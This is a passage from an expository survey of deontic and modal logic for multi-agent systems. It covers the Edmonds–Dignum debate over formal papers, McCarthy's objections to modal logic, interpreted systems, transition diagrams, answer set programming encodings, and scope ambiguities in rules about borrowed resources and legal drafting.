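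Edmonds also describes how the pursuit of expressive power can empty a theory of content. A philosopher proposes a thesis, somebody finds a counterexample, and the philosopher generalises the thesis to cover it. For example, the thesis might be that one must keep one's promises. A driver who stops to help at an accident and misses an appointment seems to be a counterexample, so the philosopher adds "unless a stronger duty intervenes". Then somebody points out promises made under threat, so the philosopher adds "or the promise was not binding". After several more rounds, the principle has no counterexamples but gives very little guidance to a designer who has to decide when a taxi may abandon a booking. Edmonds thinks the familiar words, which remain as labels, give the impression that filling in the details could restore the theory's relevance, but he says this does not work in practice.

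This is a fair warning, but the damage comes from answering counterexamples with vaguer terms. The designer could instead answer each one with a specific exception, such as "unless a passenger needs urgent medical help", and the rule would then give more guidance than before.

Sonenberg's reply about the value of a natural notation hardly disagrees with Edmonds, who also thinks that ease of use is what counts. Dignum concedes that he did not strictly need deontic logic. So the question for any logic is whether it makes a task easier than the alternatives do. To answer it, somebody would have to do the same task in two notations and compare the results, since encoding one more example can't settle it.

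*Reasoning About Other Agents* (Reich, 2004) is about agents that reason about other agents' reasoning, as when a driver slows down because she thinks a cyclist thinks she has not seen him. Reich does at least compare logic with "black box" methods such as neural networks and with decision-theoretical models such as game theory, using four criteria: whether a method can represent everything it needs to, whether people can understand it, whether they can change it, and whether a computer can run it. Reich argues that logic compares favourably on the first three. Reich does not list the fourth as an advantage, though it matters most to somebody who wants to run a simulation. The comparison also does not favour a particular logic, so it supports first-order logic as much as deontic logic.

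Fasli explains why there are so many logics of agents. Researchers have not agreed on which attitudes an agent needs. Some start from knowledge and others from belief, some add desires and others goals, wishes or preferences, and the relations between attitudes become more complicated as a theory includes more of them. Researchers also start from different base logics. Fasli thinks the abundance may do no harm, because some of the theories may turn out to be complementary, and people can merge them only if they have access to one another's work. But it is a problem for a common language, because two researchers who both write I for "intends" may be using different axioms for it.

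### Readers who cannot check the formulas

At the RASTA workshop, defenders of logic said that it aids communication because it lets people be precise about their ideas. Edmonds agrees that a formal system gives everybody "an unambiguous common referent", even when the system is totally misguided, and he sees why that attracts researchers in fields where people use key terms differently. But he says that whether it helps people communicate is an empirical matter, and he doubts that it did at RASTA, where only a small minority could read the formulas fluently.

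He offers no data, only his view of one audience. A later section describes other researchers' experiments on how well people read formal notation. Dignum and Sonenberg do not claim that the RASTA audience could follow the formulas. They say that authors have different audiences in mind and should explain why their work is relevant to the field as well as what they did. That amounts to accepting that authors cannot communicate everything through formulas alone.

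The idea of a common language is weaker if some of the people who are meant to share it can't read the formulas. A lawyer and a programmer may face the same problem with overdue library books, but a formula helps them discuss it only if both can read it. If the lawyer needs an English paraphrase, they are communicating in English, and the lawyer has to trust that the paraphrase matches the formula.

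Edmonds goes further and argues that notation protects weak ideas from criticism. Readers who cannot follow the formulas cannot evaluate the ideas in them, so that is left to an "in crowd" who mostly sympathise with the approach already. He is almost certain that nobody at RASTA would have discussed whether the formal papers were worthwhile if he, a critic who happened to know formal logic, had not been there. He does not claim that the authors intend this.

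Fasli claims nearly the opposite. She counts it as an advantage of a formal model that researchers can easily trace problems in the intuitions behind it. Both claims may be true, but of different readers. A trained logician can easily spot the slip in her own definition of social commitment, but almost nobody else would notice it.

Researchers in this field sometimes criticize one another's work, as Jones, Artikis and Pitt did with the model of normative power. But these critics mostly ask whether a formula captures a concept correctly. Edmonds wants reviewers to ask whether a paper was worth writing even if its formulas do this, and people who enjoy formal work for its own sake have less reason to ask that.

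### Extending a theory that nobody has validated

Edmonds says that some authors in multi-agent systems research write as if simple logics of duty and knowledge were already established and only the details remained to be argued over, when in fact "this style of formalism still has everything to prove". He draws on the historian Thomas Kuhn's distinction between normal and revolutionary periods in science. In normal science, researchers share a tested framework and build on each other's work, so a physicist can derive a new consequence of an accepted theory without having to show again that the theory works. In revolutionary periods, people from different backgrounds compete with different methods, and nobody can take a framework for granted. Edmonds places the study of multi-agent systems in a revolutionary period.

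This is also Edmonds's answer to Conte. He agrees that researchers need some theory, because without it they could learn only about single cases. But a theory can be moderately abstract, such as a model of one kind of electronic market. Physicists developed useful theories long before anyone looked for a theory of everything. Edmonds thinks that very general theories based on intuition can do harm, because they influence what evidence people look for. His example is Aristotle's incorrect anatomy, which helped delay the spread of accurate knowledge from dissection.

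Dignum and Sonenberg reply that theory and practice develop in parallel in physics and chemistry, with each sometimes leading the other. Dignum gives the example of BDI logic, whose shortcomings made it impossible to implement agents from the logic alone. Partly in reaction, researchers developed KARO, a framework based on dynamic logic that describes agents by their knowledge, abilities and opportunities. At the time, Dignum and his colleagues were developing a programming language, 3APL, directly from KARO, and a first version was already running. In his view, an inadequate theory had led to a better one and then to software. Meanwhile, many other groups built agent platforms with only a vague connection to BDI theory, or none, so he doesn't see how the theory can have held anybody back.

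In his review of Wooldridge, Edmonds separates three strands of the BDI approach: Bratman's philosophy of intention, the logics, and the working programs. He finds that the logics take only general inspiration from Bratman, that the programs depend only weakly on the logics, and that little more than an analogy connects all three. He accepts that the analogy can guide programmers. But if programmers took only the analogy from BDI logic, they didn't need the axioms.

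In his answer to Dignum and Sonenberg, Edmonds adds that nobody had shown that the properties of BDI logics were pivotal to the programming languages advertised as BDI, such as dMARS. He says that because BDI was popular, people made many papers look as if they were about BDI agents when they were not. He thinks the real disagreement is over how to treat empty formal papers. As he reads Dignum and Sonenberg, they also deplore these papers but treat them as irritating, inevitable background noise, whereas he thinks that they waste researchers' time and that reviewers can prevent them. He admits that nobody will ever be able to prove which view is correct.

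3APL is the best evidence for Dignum's side, because the logic came first and the language was built directly on it. It shows that this research can lead to software. To show that the logic also clarified ideas, Dignum would have to identify something in the language that its designers would have got wrong without it, and he does not.

### Time, context and numbers

Edmonds also complains that researchers choose the wrong logics. Most of the papers he has in mind use a propositional logic, which cannot refer to individual things or quantities, and do not treat time or context explicitly.

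To show why time matters, Edmonds gives the example of a person who wants to go for a walk tomorrow and so, today, cancels a meeting scheduled for then. Anyone using a logic without time has to include the timing in the basic statements. One letter then stands for "the world is such that I will be walking tomorrow", and another for something like "I will take an action which I believe will prevent a future event that would stop me walking tomorrow". Edmonds calls these propositions ludicrous. The logic's rules cannot analyse the connection between goal and action, which is what needs explaining, because it is inside the letters.

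His statement that almost all deontic and BDI logics lack an explicit element of time is too strong. Time branches into different futures in Rao and Georgeff's models, Fasli's language has operators for "next", "eventually" and "until", and KARO takes its account of action from dynamic logic. The statement does hold for SDL. Temporal operators also do not always solve the problem, since Fasli's formulas give only a static picture even with them. She suggests adding a separate transition model to show how the system moves from one state to the next. Dignum and Sonenberg also envisage using logic to check a static description against some constraints and another formal model to describe how the system develops.

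Edmonds says that the typical paper assumes all the reasoning takes place within a single context, though people's norms and intentions often involve several. A taxi has to follow traffic law on a public road, and in the company's depot it may have to follow the staff's instructions. A propositional logic can record this change in norms only by adding a condition such as "the taxi is in the depot" to every rule, and someone has to think of all the conditions beforehand.

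Edmonds suspects that these logics leave out numbers for a different reason, although few multi-agent systems do without them. If the city fines speeding taxis €10 for every km/h above the limit, a propositional logic needs a separate letter and rule for each possible speed, and it cannot work out the fine for a speed that nobody listed. Edmonds presumes that logicians leave arithmetic out because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent system of proof can prove every truth of arithmetic. Without numbers, a logic can be complete, meaning that its axioms prove everything that is valid in it, as SDL's do. He calls this changing the problem to suit the tool, because nobody will ever prove all the properties of a realistic multi-agent system anyway.

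He is right that completeness is worth little to a designer who needs the fines, but the choice between the two is less stark than he suggests. Gödel's theorem applies to arithmetic with both addition and multiplication. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the arithmetic of whole numbers with addition alone has a complete set of axioms. This arithmetic is enough to compare a speed with a limit and add up €10 fines.

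Edmonds would like to see a logic whose models are the possible histories of a multi-agent system, together with a demonstration that certain formulas hold in all of them. He accepts that a logic with time, context, numbers and the beliefs of several agents would be much messier than the usual ones, but says this is appropriate because most multi-agent systems are messy. If most of the RASTA audience could not follow the simple logics, even fewer would follow this one, so he would need to justify it by its results and not as a means of communication.

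### Which papers to accept

The practical outcome of the argument is a set of standards for reviewers. Edmonds would judge a formal paper by what its author claims to offer:

- If the logic is for designing multi-agent systems, the author should demonstrate that people can design a working system with it.
- If it is for understanding them, the author should use it to make a successful prediction or give a credible explanation.
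- If the paper is pure mathematics, it should contain substantial theorems and proofs that show the system's generality and inferential power.

Edmonds would reject papers that offer only single cases, intuitions and expressive power, and he would expect an author to prove more when the theory is more abstract. Dignum does well by these standards. Edmonds calls him in many ways an ideal person to answer the criticism, because Dignum applies logic in real implementations that address real problems.

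One objection is that mathematicians have often developed systems that had no use at the time but later proved immensely useful. Edmonds gives four answers. Researchers now have far more formal systems than they can keep track of, so a new one needs a stronger justification than it once did. Philosophy and pure mathematics already accommodate purely conceptual systems, and an author who presents one elsewhere implies that it is relevant there. Even examiners in pure mathematics ask whether a result is important once they are satisfied that it is sound. Finally, cheap computers have made it relatively easy to test a formal system on relevant cases, whereas earlier researchers had to choose systems mostly on a priori grounds.

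The last answer is most persuasive for software, since anyone who proposes a logic for trading agents can build a small market and try it. It is less persuasive for theories of human societies, where collecting evidence about people takes the most effort. Dignum and Sonenberg's remark that some implementations take considerable time also weakens this answer.

Dignum had another worry about the standards, and at first did not want to reply. He thought that if reviewers adopted them, logicians would go on writing the same papers but stop sending them to workshops like RASTA. The community would split in two, and people who use logic and people who use simulations would no longer learn from each other. Dignum and Sonenberg agree that researchers publish more papers than are worth reading, but not that a whole strand of work is harmful. They advise reviewers to ask whether a paper fills a gap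 in the literature or fills "a much needed gap", meaning one that should have been left unfilled. This gives a reviewer much less to check than Edmonds's list.

Dignum and Sonenberg largely concede the point about social simulation. Social scientists run simulations to find out what a large group will do, so the agents have to learn and adapt, and fully specifying their behaviour would defeat the purpose. Researchers can formulate general theses about such a society only after extensive experiments. From this viewpoint, Dignum and Sonenberg say, using logical formalisms "seems premature". They expect logic to be most useful for systems that people design for a specific task, such as managing workflow or business transactions. Edmonds predicts hundreds of essentially different species of multi-agent system, which researchers will have to study one by one, as biologists do. Dignum and Sonenberg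 agree, and conclude that anyone who formalises an intuition should specify which kinds of system it is about.

Fasli concedes less on this point, since she still wants formal models to guide simulations. But she acknowledges that people can build successful simulations without a formal model, and she has not yet built a simulation from her own formulas. Her article is one of three in a 2004 special section of the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* on the dispute. The editors invited analyses of logic's weaknesses as well as its uses, but Dignum and colleagues report that all the resulting papers advocated logic in some way. They left readers to decide whether any of the three met Edmonds's criteria.

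## The case for exact languages other than modal logic

Edmonds wanted logics with time, context and numbers, but he mostly complained about what researchers do with a logic. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, had already objected to the modal operators themselves. He thought machines would need formal logic and would have to reason about what agents know, want, intend and owe. In *Modality, Si! Modal Logic, No!*, McCarthy (1997) argues that modal logic seems too limited for this. He admits he has no proof, and offers his examples as challenges to modal logicians.

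### Owing money and knowing a telephone number

People invent new kinds of obligation as they need them, such as debts, or the duties that the Bill of Rights imposes on the US government. McCarthy does not think these belong to basic logic, and he says that adding one should take "no more fuss than introducing a new predicate". In first-order logic, a programmer can write owes(customer, bank, 100) and start using it, whereas a new modal operator normally needs its own accessibility relation and axioms, and a proof that the two match. McCarthy also wants programs to introduce new modalities for themselves, which is easier if they only have to add a predicate.

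But nothing about debt follows from owes(customer, bank, 100) until somebody adds axioms, for instance that payment cancels the debt. Without them, the symbol's meaning depends on how people read the English word, which is what Jones, Artikis and Pitt disliked about "mandators". Some of the fuss that McCarthy wants to avoid is needed to decide what the new word means.

Another of his examples is the sentence "Pat knows Mike's telephone number". A knowledge operator attaches to a whole statement, as in "Pat knows that it is raining", but a telephone number is not a statement. A simple first-order predicate, knows(pat, telephone(mike)), has a different problem. Suppose Mike and Mary share a telephone, so that telephone(mike) = telephone(mary). In first-order logic, equal terms can replace each other, so it would follow that Pat knows Mary's number, even if Pat doesn't know they share a telephone.

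McCarthy solves this problem by distinguishing things from concepts of things, which he writes with capital letters. Telephone(Mike) and Telephone(Mary) are different concepts of the same number. So knows(pat, Telephone(Mike)) and ¬knows(pat, Telephone(Mary)) can both be true, and the logic is still first-order.

Modal logic with quantifiers can handle the sentence too. Let K stand for "Pat knows that". The formula ∃x K(telephone(mike) = x) means that Mike has the same number in every world compatible with what Pat knows. If Mary's number varies across those worlds, the corresponding formula about Mary is false, even though she and Mike have the same number in the actual world. McCarthy anticipates this answer, but thinks that "quantifying in", where a quantifier outside the operator binds a variable inside it, is likely to be a nuisance. One difficulty is that the modeller has to decide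 whether the same objects exist in all the worlds.

Modal logicians responded to the challenge. Wansing's (1998) journal editorial, *Modality, Of Course! Modal Logic, Si!*, defended modal logic. Joseph Halpern, who had used logics of knowledge to analyse distributed computer systems, followed with *On the Adequacy of Modal Logic*. The *Debate about the Use of Modal Logic in Knowledge Representation*, from the Research Area of Reasoning about Actions and Change, lists five contributions, the last of them a second paper by Halpern.

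McCarthy accepted that Halpern had met the original challenges by using modal predicate logic, which combines the modal operators with "all" and "some". He objected that this logic is highly undecidable, and added a harder challenge. It is a puzzle in which Mr S knows the sum of two numbers and Mr P knows their product, and each works out the numbers from what the other says about whether he knows them. A program that solves it has to represent the fact that at the start Mr P knows only the product.

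A logic is undecidable if no program can tell in every case whether a formula is valid. The undecidability of modal predicate logic is a weak argument for McCarthy's side, because first-order logic is undecidable too. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any valid first-order formula, but the same is true of any modal predicate logic that a program can translate into first-order logic. The objection therefore applies only to richer systems, such as some with an operator for "all I know is". In the telephone number example, the choice between the two languages is mostly a matter of convenience.

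### A duty in first-order logic

The difference is easier to judge with one formula written both ways. The method that logicians call the standard translation treats worlds as ordinary objects. Let R(w, v) mean that v is an ideal alternative of w, and let Keeps(v) mean that the taxi keeps to the speed limit in v. At a world w, the formula Ok ∧ ¬k becomes:

∀v (R(w, v) → Keeps(v)) ∧ ¬Keeps(w)

In English, the taxi keeps to the limit in every ideal alternative of w, but not in w. Axiom D becomes ∀w ∃v R(w, v), which means every world has an ideal alternative. The translation of every SDL theorem follows from this assumption alone in first-order logic, so anyone with an ordinary theorem prover can reason in SDL without learning it first.

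The first-order language can also express things that SDL cannot, such as that something is wrong in the actual world, without specifying which duty somebody has violated. In first-order terms this is ¬R(w, w), which means that w is not one of its own ideal alternatives. No SDL formula has this meaning. Suppose the only ideal alternative to a world w is an exact copy, w′, and the only ideal alternative to w′ is w′ itself. Every SDL formula then has the same truth value at w as at w′, but R(w, w) is false and R(w′, w′) is true. Anderson could express that something is wrong only because he had added the constant s.

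R can also take more arguments. For knowledge, McCarthy uses a relation A(w1, w2, person, time), which means that in w1, as far as the person can tell at that time, the actual world might be w2. When somebody learns a fact, only the previously possible worlds in which it is true remain possible.

He used this to formalise the puzzle of the three wise men. A king puts a white or black spot on each man's forehead and tells them that at least one spot is white. Each man can see the other two spots but not his own. In fact all three are white. The king asks them all whether they know their own colour, and keeps asking. The reasoning goes like this:

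1. At first there are seven possible worlds: three with one white spot, three with two and one with three.
2. All three men answer "No". A man who saw two black spots would have known that his own was white, so the worlds with one white spot drop out. Four remain.
3. They all answer "No" again. In a world with two white spots, each man with a white spot would see one white and one black, and would now know his own colour. Those worlds drop out too.
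4. Only the world with three white spots remains, so at the third question they all answer "Yes".

Since the relation includes the time, the formulas can describe how knowledge changes from one question to the next. A similar relation for duties could include the debtor, the creditor and the date, none of which appear in SDL's operator O.

The main loss from giving up modal notation is brevity. The computer scientists Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli defended the notation on the ground that it singles out one parameter as more important than the rest and leaves it implicit. In their work on programs the parameter was time, and in SDL it is the world. McCarthy quotes their argument in his memo *Denigrating modal (especially temporal) logic* (1981). Leaving one parameter implicit helps when everything depends on it, but helps less with a debt, where the parties and the date matter as much as the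 world does.

A program can always determine whether an SDL formula is valid, and this remains true after the formula is translated into first-order logic. No program can do this for all first-order formulas, but the translations need only two variables, and programs can decide the validity of first-order formulas with two variables. Validity can become undecidable only if the modeller uses the extra expressive power of first-order logic.

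### What an operator stands for

The translation does not explain what makes a world ideal, so R(w, v) needs explaining as much as O did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI safety, makes a similar complaint about modal logic in general. In his view, philosophers who cannot analyse a notion such as possibility give it a symbol instead, build a logic around the symbol, and then point to how precisely they have defined their language. He wants to know what computation in people's heads leads them to judge that something is possible, because anyone who builds an AI has to write a computation of that kind.

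Yudkowsky is discussing possibility and necessity, but a designer of driverless taxis could say the same about O. The designer needs a procedure for sorting situations into ideal and non-ideal ones, but in SDL that sorting is already given.

This is a fair criticism of anyone who offers SDL as an explanation of duty. But SDL can also describe how duties relate to one another, and a designer can test a procedure against that description. If the procedure classifies the same act as both obligatory and forbidden, the designer has found either a mistake or a reason to reject axiom D.

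A researcher who analyses computer programs has given another defence against complaints like Yudkowsky's. The researcher uses dynamic logic, where the action a in [a]p is a statement in a programming language whose definition settles what a does. Software can therefore translate any formula of the logic into first-order logic. The researcher hardly ever does this, because the modal version is closer to how people think about programs. On this view, an operator is acceptable if people can define it without using it.

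O formally passes this test, because its translation does not contain O. But the English gloss on R, "everything goes as the norms require", brings back the notion of duty. Unlike the statements of a programming language, an "ideal alternative" has no definition that avoids mentioning duty until somebody supplies one.

### Correct and faulty states

In *Deontic Interpreted Systems*, Lomuscio and Sergot complain that researchers in multi-agent systems usually borrow their semantics from analytic philosophy. They doubt that this semantics is the best option for distributed computing, even if it suits its original purpose, which they say people already dispute. Because there is no clear correspondence between a possible-worlds model and a running system, engineers have little use for theorems about such models, and logicians can offer them only formulas.

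Their remedy starts from interpreted systems, which Halpern and colleagues had developed to study knowledge in computer networks. Each agent has a set of local states, and its current local state contains all the information the agent has, such as the values of its variables. A global state combines one local state for each agent with a state of the environment, which includes information such as messages in transit. Lomuscio and Sergot divide each agent's local states into green ones, which its specification allows, and red ones, which it does not. For example, a state in which the agent has crashed would be red.

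Let C_i p mean that p is true in every global state in which agent i is green. Lomuscio and Sergot also write this operator as □(g_i → p), where □ means "in every global state" and g_i means "agent i is in a green state". This is Kanger's definition of duty, □(d → p), with g_i in place of d. It avoids the circularity of Kanger's version because an engineer can list the green states. Someone still has to decide which states are green, but others can inspect that decision.

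They apply the system to a standard communication problem, in which a sender must transmit one bit over a channel that may lose messages. The sender keeps sending the bit until it gets an acknowledgement. The receiver stays silent until it gets the bit, and then sends acknowledgements forever. If both follow this protocol, a sender that has received an acknowledgement knows that the receiver knows the bit.

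Now suppose that the receiver may malfunction and acknowledge a bit it has not received. Lomuscio and Sergot add local states for this and colour them red. An agent knows p if p is true in every global state in which the agent's own local state is the same as now. When the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, there are at least two such states:

| Sender's local state | Receiver's local state | Colour of the receiver's state | Receiver knows the bit |
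|---|---|---|---|
| bit is 0, acknowledgement received | bit 0 received | green | yes |
| bit is 0, acknowledgement received | no bit received, acknowledgement sent in error | red | no |

The sender cannot tell these apart, so it no longer knows that the receiver knows the bit. But the second row is red, and Lomuscio and Sergot define another operator that ignores red rows, for what one agent knows on the assumption that another is working correctly. In this sense the sender does know that the receiver knows the bit. Lomuscio and Sergot also consider a receiver that gets the bit but may fail to acknowledge it. This fault is less serious because any acknowledgement that arrives is still reliable. Finally, they add a controller that blocks false acknowledgements, and what the sender knows then depends on the assumption that the controller works.

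An engineer can use these results to find out which guarantees survive which faults, and every symbol refers to something in the system. This answers Yudkowsky's complaint better than SDL can. Lomuscio and Sergot warn that their operator does not mean "it is obligatory for agent i that", and they say they are not trying to characterise obligation.

The warning matters because the operator cannot express many ordinary duties. The same local states are green whatever the current global state, so C_i q is true in all global states or none. Take the rule that a borrower who returns a book late must pay a fine. The formula p → C_i q cannot capture this rule, because the truth of C_i q does not depend on whether the borrower is late. Colouring the states doesn't help either. If every state in which the borrower is late is red, the colours do not distinguish having paid the fine from not having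 paid it. Lomuscio and Sergot mention that the set of green states could depend on the current state, but they do not develop this. Input/output logic, which a later section describes, starts from conditional duties of this kind.

### Norms on a transition diagram

Other researchers don't use a deontic operator. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* uses transition diagrams, in which each node is a state of the system and each arrow is a combination of actions that leads from one state to another. In one example, two trains run in opposite directions around a circular railway, on separate tracks except where both pass through one narrow tunnel. Each train is in the tunnel, waiting to enter it, or away from it, so there are nine joint states. At each step, each train either moves or stays where it is. The designer wants to rule out the state in which both trains are in the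 tunnel.

The norm forbids either train to stop in the tunnel, and forbids the eastbound train to enter it unless the westbound train is away. The designer represents the norm by deleting the arrows for the forbidden moves. A model checker, a program that searches the possible states, can then verify that the remaining arrows never lead to a crash. This example is small enough to check by hand. Because neither train may stop in the tunnel, both can be there together only if they enter at the same step. The eastbound train would then have to enter while the westbound train is waiting, which the norm forbids.

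The same exercise suggests that the norm is stricter than this diagram requires. Suppose the westbound train is in the tunnel and the eastbound train is waiting. In the diagram, if both move, one leaves as the other enters, so they are never in the tunnel together. Real trains would probably meet head-on at the tunnel mouth, which the diagram is too simple to show. A designer who trusted the formal model would remove a useful rule, even though the model is exact.

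Deleting the forbidden arrows turns the norm into a constraint. Bench-Capon recommends this for software in which the designer can disable an action, and for working out what would happen if everybody complied. He agrees with Jones and Sergot that deontic modalities matter when violations need to be considered. But his diagrams can also keep the forbidden arrows. The designer can add an official, a fining action and new states that record the fine. Or the designer can label each arrow with the values it promotes or demotes, such as progress and safety, and add compliance with the norm as another value.

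A fine in such a diagram may be a penalty or a price. Bench-Capon points out that a library may prefer the income to having the book on its shelves, and a borrower may be happy to pay to keep it longer, so the fine is a charge for an extra service. A fine meant to prevent train crashes can have the same arrows. He distinguishes the two by whether the authority and the person who pays find the resulting state acceptable, which works if somebody has recorded their preferences. With an operator for duty, a designer can state that the borrower ought to have returned the book, even if the library prefers the income.

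### Norms as constraints in a program

Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP*, translate duties directly into answer set programming (ASP). A programmer writes rules, and the computer finds the answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. ASP has two kinds of negation: `-k` means that k is definitely false, and `not k` means that the program cannot establish k. The duty Ok, that the taxi keep to the limit, becomes the constraint `:- not k`, which rejects every answer set that does not include k. The constraint cannot make k true. Gupta and colleagues argue that K, D and necessitation all hold in this representation, and that it resolves the paradoxes of deontic logic, which a later section explains.

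Their longest example is about a borrowed car. Jones has to return Smith's car, and if he returns it, he should do so by noon and with about as much charge as it had. The program treats times and battery levels as numbers, which Edmonds found lacking in the usual logics. In one test, Jones falls sick at 8:00 and returns the car at 14:00, with the charge down from 200 to 195. The program allows a drop of less than 5%, so the charge is acceptable. The program reports one exception, fail_to_return_by_noon, and can print a derivation that traces it to the sickness.

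The program depends heavily on such exceptions. If a taxi speeds, the plain constraint `:- not k` leaves no answer set, much as the bank's database broke down when the debt passed its limit. Gupta and colleagues therefore write duties so that certain conditions cancel them. Sickness, for example, cancels the noon deadline. If Jones forgets the time and returns the car at 14:00, none of these conditions holds, and again there is no answer set.

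The programmer could make the obligation end once the deadline is missed, as Gupta and colleagues do for some duties. They say that a human would also drop an obligation once it has been violated. That is doubtful, since most people would say that Jones still ought to have been on time. They also say that, unlike Anderson, they need no notion of violation. But fail_to_return_by_noon works much like the separate violation markers that Meyer and colleagues gave to each norm.

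The translation also removes the distinction between O(q → p) and q → Op, since both become `:- q, not p`. Let q be "the taxi has hit another car" and p be "the taxi stops". If there are no collisions in the ideal alternatives, q is false in all of them, and for that reason alone SDL makes both O(q → p) and O(q → ¬p) true. The second seems to require the taxi to drive on. Only q → Op gives a taxi that has actually hit a car a duty to stop. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the two formulas evaluate q in different worlds, and call it a coincidence that both become the same constraint. A programmer who only wants taxis to stop after collisions may not need the distinction, but a lawyer who has to decide which of the two a regulation means cannot express the answer in the program.

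These problems come from the direct translation, and other uses of ASP avoid some of them. Gupta and colleagues report that Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre introduced separate predicates for the deontic operators. An answer set can then contain both the taxi's duty to keep to the speed limit and the fact that it is speeding.

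## What it means to make a sentence about duties more precise

Defenders and critics of deontic logic both value precision, but they don't always mean the same thing by it. Dignum and Sonenberg used logic to make their intuitions about goals and desires more precise. Edmonds objects that a precise theory can still be wrong about agents, and that few of his colleagues can read the formulas. These claims are compatible, because a sentence about duties can become more precise in four different ways:

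- Its grammar no longer allows more than one reading.
- Its vague words get clearer boundaries, so that people can tell what counts as, say, "returning" something.
- It comes closer to what the speaker meant.
- Other people understand it better.

A formula can remove a grammatical ambiguity from a sentence without making it more precise in any other way. For example, a depot where delivery robots share spare batteries might have the rule "An agent that takes the resource must return it or pay."

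### Four readings of one rule

Let t stand for "the agent takes the resource", r for "the agent returns it" and p for "the agent pays". Anyone who writes the rule in SDL has to decide whether the duty covers the whole conditional (wide scope), O(t → (r ∨ p)), or only the consequent (narrow scope), t → O(r ∨ p).

The writer also has to decide where "or" belongs. O(r ∨ p) is a single duty, which the robot can meet either by returning the battery or by paying. O(r) ∨ O(p) means that the robot has a duty to return the battery or a duty to pay, without settling which. Someone who has forgotten the details might mean this when they say, "The robot must return it or pay, but ask the manager which."

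The two choices produce four formulas, and two situations are enough to tell them apart. In both situations, the robot has taken a battery. In situation A it should have left the battery alone, so in the only ideal alternative it takes nothing, returns nothing and pays nothing. In situation B there are two ideal alternatives, and the robot takes the battery in both. In one it returns the battery without paying, and in the other it pays without returning it.

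| Scope | Position of "or" | Formula | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wide | inside the duty | O(t → (r ∨ p)) | true | true |
| narrow | inside the duty | t → O(r ∨ p) | false | true |
| wide | between two duties | O(t → r) ∨ O(t → p) | true | false |
| narrow | between two duties | t → (Or ∨ Op) | false | false |

In situation A, t is false in the ideal alternative, so any conditional that starts with t is true there, and both wide-scope formulas are true. But r and p are also false there, so the robot has no duty to return or pay, and both narrow-scope formulas are false. In situation B, r ∨ p is true in both ideal alternatives, so O(r ∨ p) is true. But r is false in one alternative and p is false in the other, so Or and Op are both false.

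Scope matters if the depot has a second rule, that a robot with a duty to return or pay for one battery may not take another. With narrow scope, O(r ∨ p) follows once the robot has taken a battery, so the ban applies. With wide scope, axiom K yields O(r ∨ p) only if the robot had a duty to take the battery. A robot that took one improperly and neither returned nor paid for it has broken the wide-scope rule, but the second rule does not ban it from taking another.

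Wide scope is more useful to a robot that is still making plans. The wide-scope formula O(t → (r ∨ p)) is equivalent to F(t ∧ ¬r ∧ ¬p), a ban on taking a battery and then neither returning it nor paying. The robot can use this ban to reject such a plan, whereas the narrow-scope formula is trivially true until the robot takes a battery. Chisholm's puzzle, which the next section explains, shows how hard it is to choose between the two.

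The position of "or" matters if the manager adds that payment is never compulsory, ¬Op. Together with Or ∨ Op, this implies that the robot has to return the battery, so a robot that pays and keeps the battery has violated a duty, whereas under O(r ∨ p) it has complied.

In standard deontic logic (SDL), Or ∨ Op implies O(r ∨ p), because whatever follows from a duty is also a duty. Sven Ove Hansson's *Preference-Based Deontic Logic (PDL)* proposes a system in which Op → O(p ∨ q) is not a theorem. Two people can therefore write the same formulas and still disagree about which one implies the other, until they also agree on a logic.

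### Allen's rewriting of laws

Legal drafters face the same choices. In *Symbolic Logic*, the American lawyer Layman Allen (1957) traced much of the litigation over statutes, contracts and wills to unintended ambiguities. He proposed keeping the clauses in English and using symbols to mark how they are connected. One horizontal line between a condition and its result means "if", and two lines mean "if and only if". According to Allen, legislatures often fail to make clear which they intend, and courts have decided such cases both ways. If a robot at the depot damaged a battery without taking it, a rule with "if" would leave open whether the robot has to pay, while a rule with "if and only if" would mean it owes nothing.

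Allen later called the method normalisation and used words in capitals, such as AND, OR and IF ... THEN, with stipulated meanings. *Language, Law, and Logic* (Allen, 1980) applies it to the US patent statute, under which a person "shall be entitled to a patent unless" one of several conditions holds, such as that others already knew of the invention. On a weak reading of "unless", the applicant is entitled to a patent if none of the conditions holds, and nothing follows if one does. On a strong reading, something also follows if a condition holds, but it isn't clear what. If g means that the applicant gets a patent, the result could be ¬Og, so that nobody has to grant one, or O¬g, so that nobody may grant one. Allen chooses O¬g in his rewritten version.

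This example supports using deontic operators, because the difference between ¬Og and O¬g is easy to miss in English. The depot could have the same problem if its rule were "The agent must return the resource unless it pays." Under that rule, a robot that has paid might have either no duty to return the battery or a duty not to return it.

Allen counts more than 4,000 senses of "unless" by multiplying independent choices. He assumes, among other things, that a court could read the word differently for two halves of the same sentence. A court is unlikely to consider more than a handful of these senses, but even the choice between ¬Og (g is not required) and O¬g (g is forbidden) could decide a case.

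Drafters can remove many structural ambiguities without logical symbols. Allen and Engholm (1980), in *The Need for Clear Structure in 'Plain Language' Legal Drafting*, discuss a US health bill that covered psychiatric care from group practices, hospitals, community mental health centres or any "other mental health clinic which furnishes comprehensive mental health services". The words from "which" onwards could restrict only the other clinics, the clinics and the centres, or all four kinds of provider. They say that billions of dollars' worth of services depended on which reading was correct. They write out all three readings in the bill's own words, using only indentation and labels to separate them.

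Allen's language is not fully exact either. He warns that his IF ... THEN differs from the arrow of ordinary propositional logic and that his definition of it is incomplete.

### Vague words become letters

Suppose the depot settles on t → O(r ∨ p), and a robot then brings its battery back three weeks later, to a different depot, with a tenth of its charge. It is still unclear whether the robot has returned the battery, because r just stands for the English clause. A model assigns r a truth value at each world, but the logic does not determine which one. The word "resource" is unclear too. If a robot drains a battery and leaves it on the shelf, it has taken electricity but no battery, and somebody has to decide whether t is true. First-order notation such as Returns(robot, battery) identifies who returns what, but it doesn't define what counts as returning.

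The depot could define "return" as bringing the battery back to the same depot by six o'clock with at least 95% of its charge. That definition would settle most cases, but it would work equally well in a rule written in English. Lawyers already write definitions like this. Allen and Saxon observe in *Controlling Inadvertent Ambiguity in the Logical Structure of Legal Drafting* that legal definitions deal almost exclusively with the vagueness of substantive terms and seldom with structure. Normalisation therefore helps drafters with structure, which their definitions seldom cover, but vague words need the same definitions in a formal language as in English.

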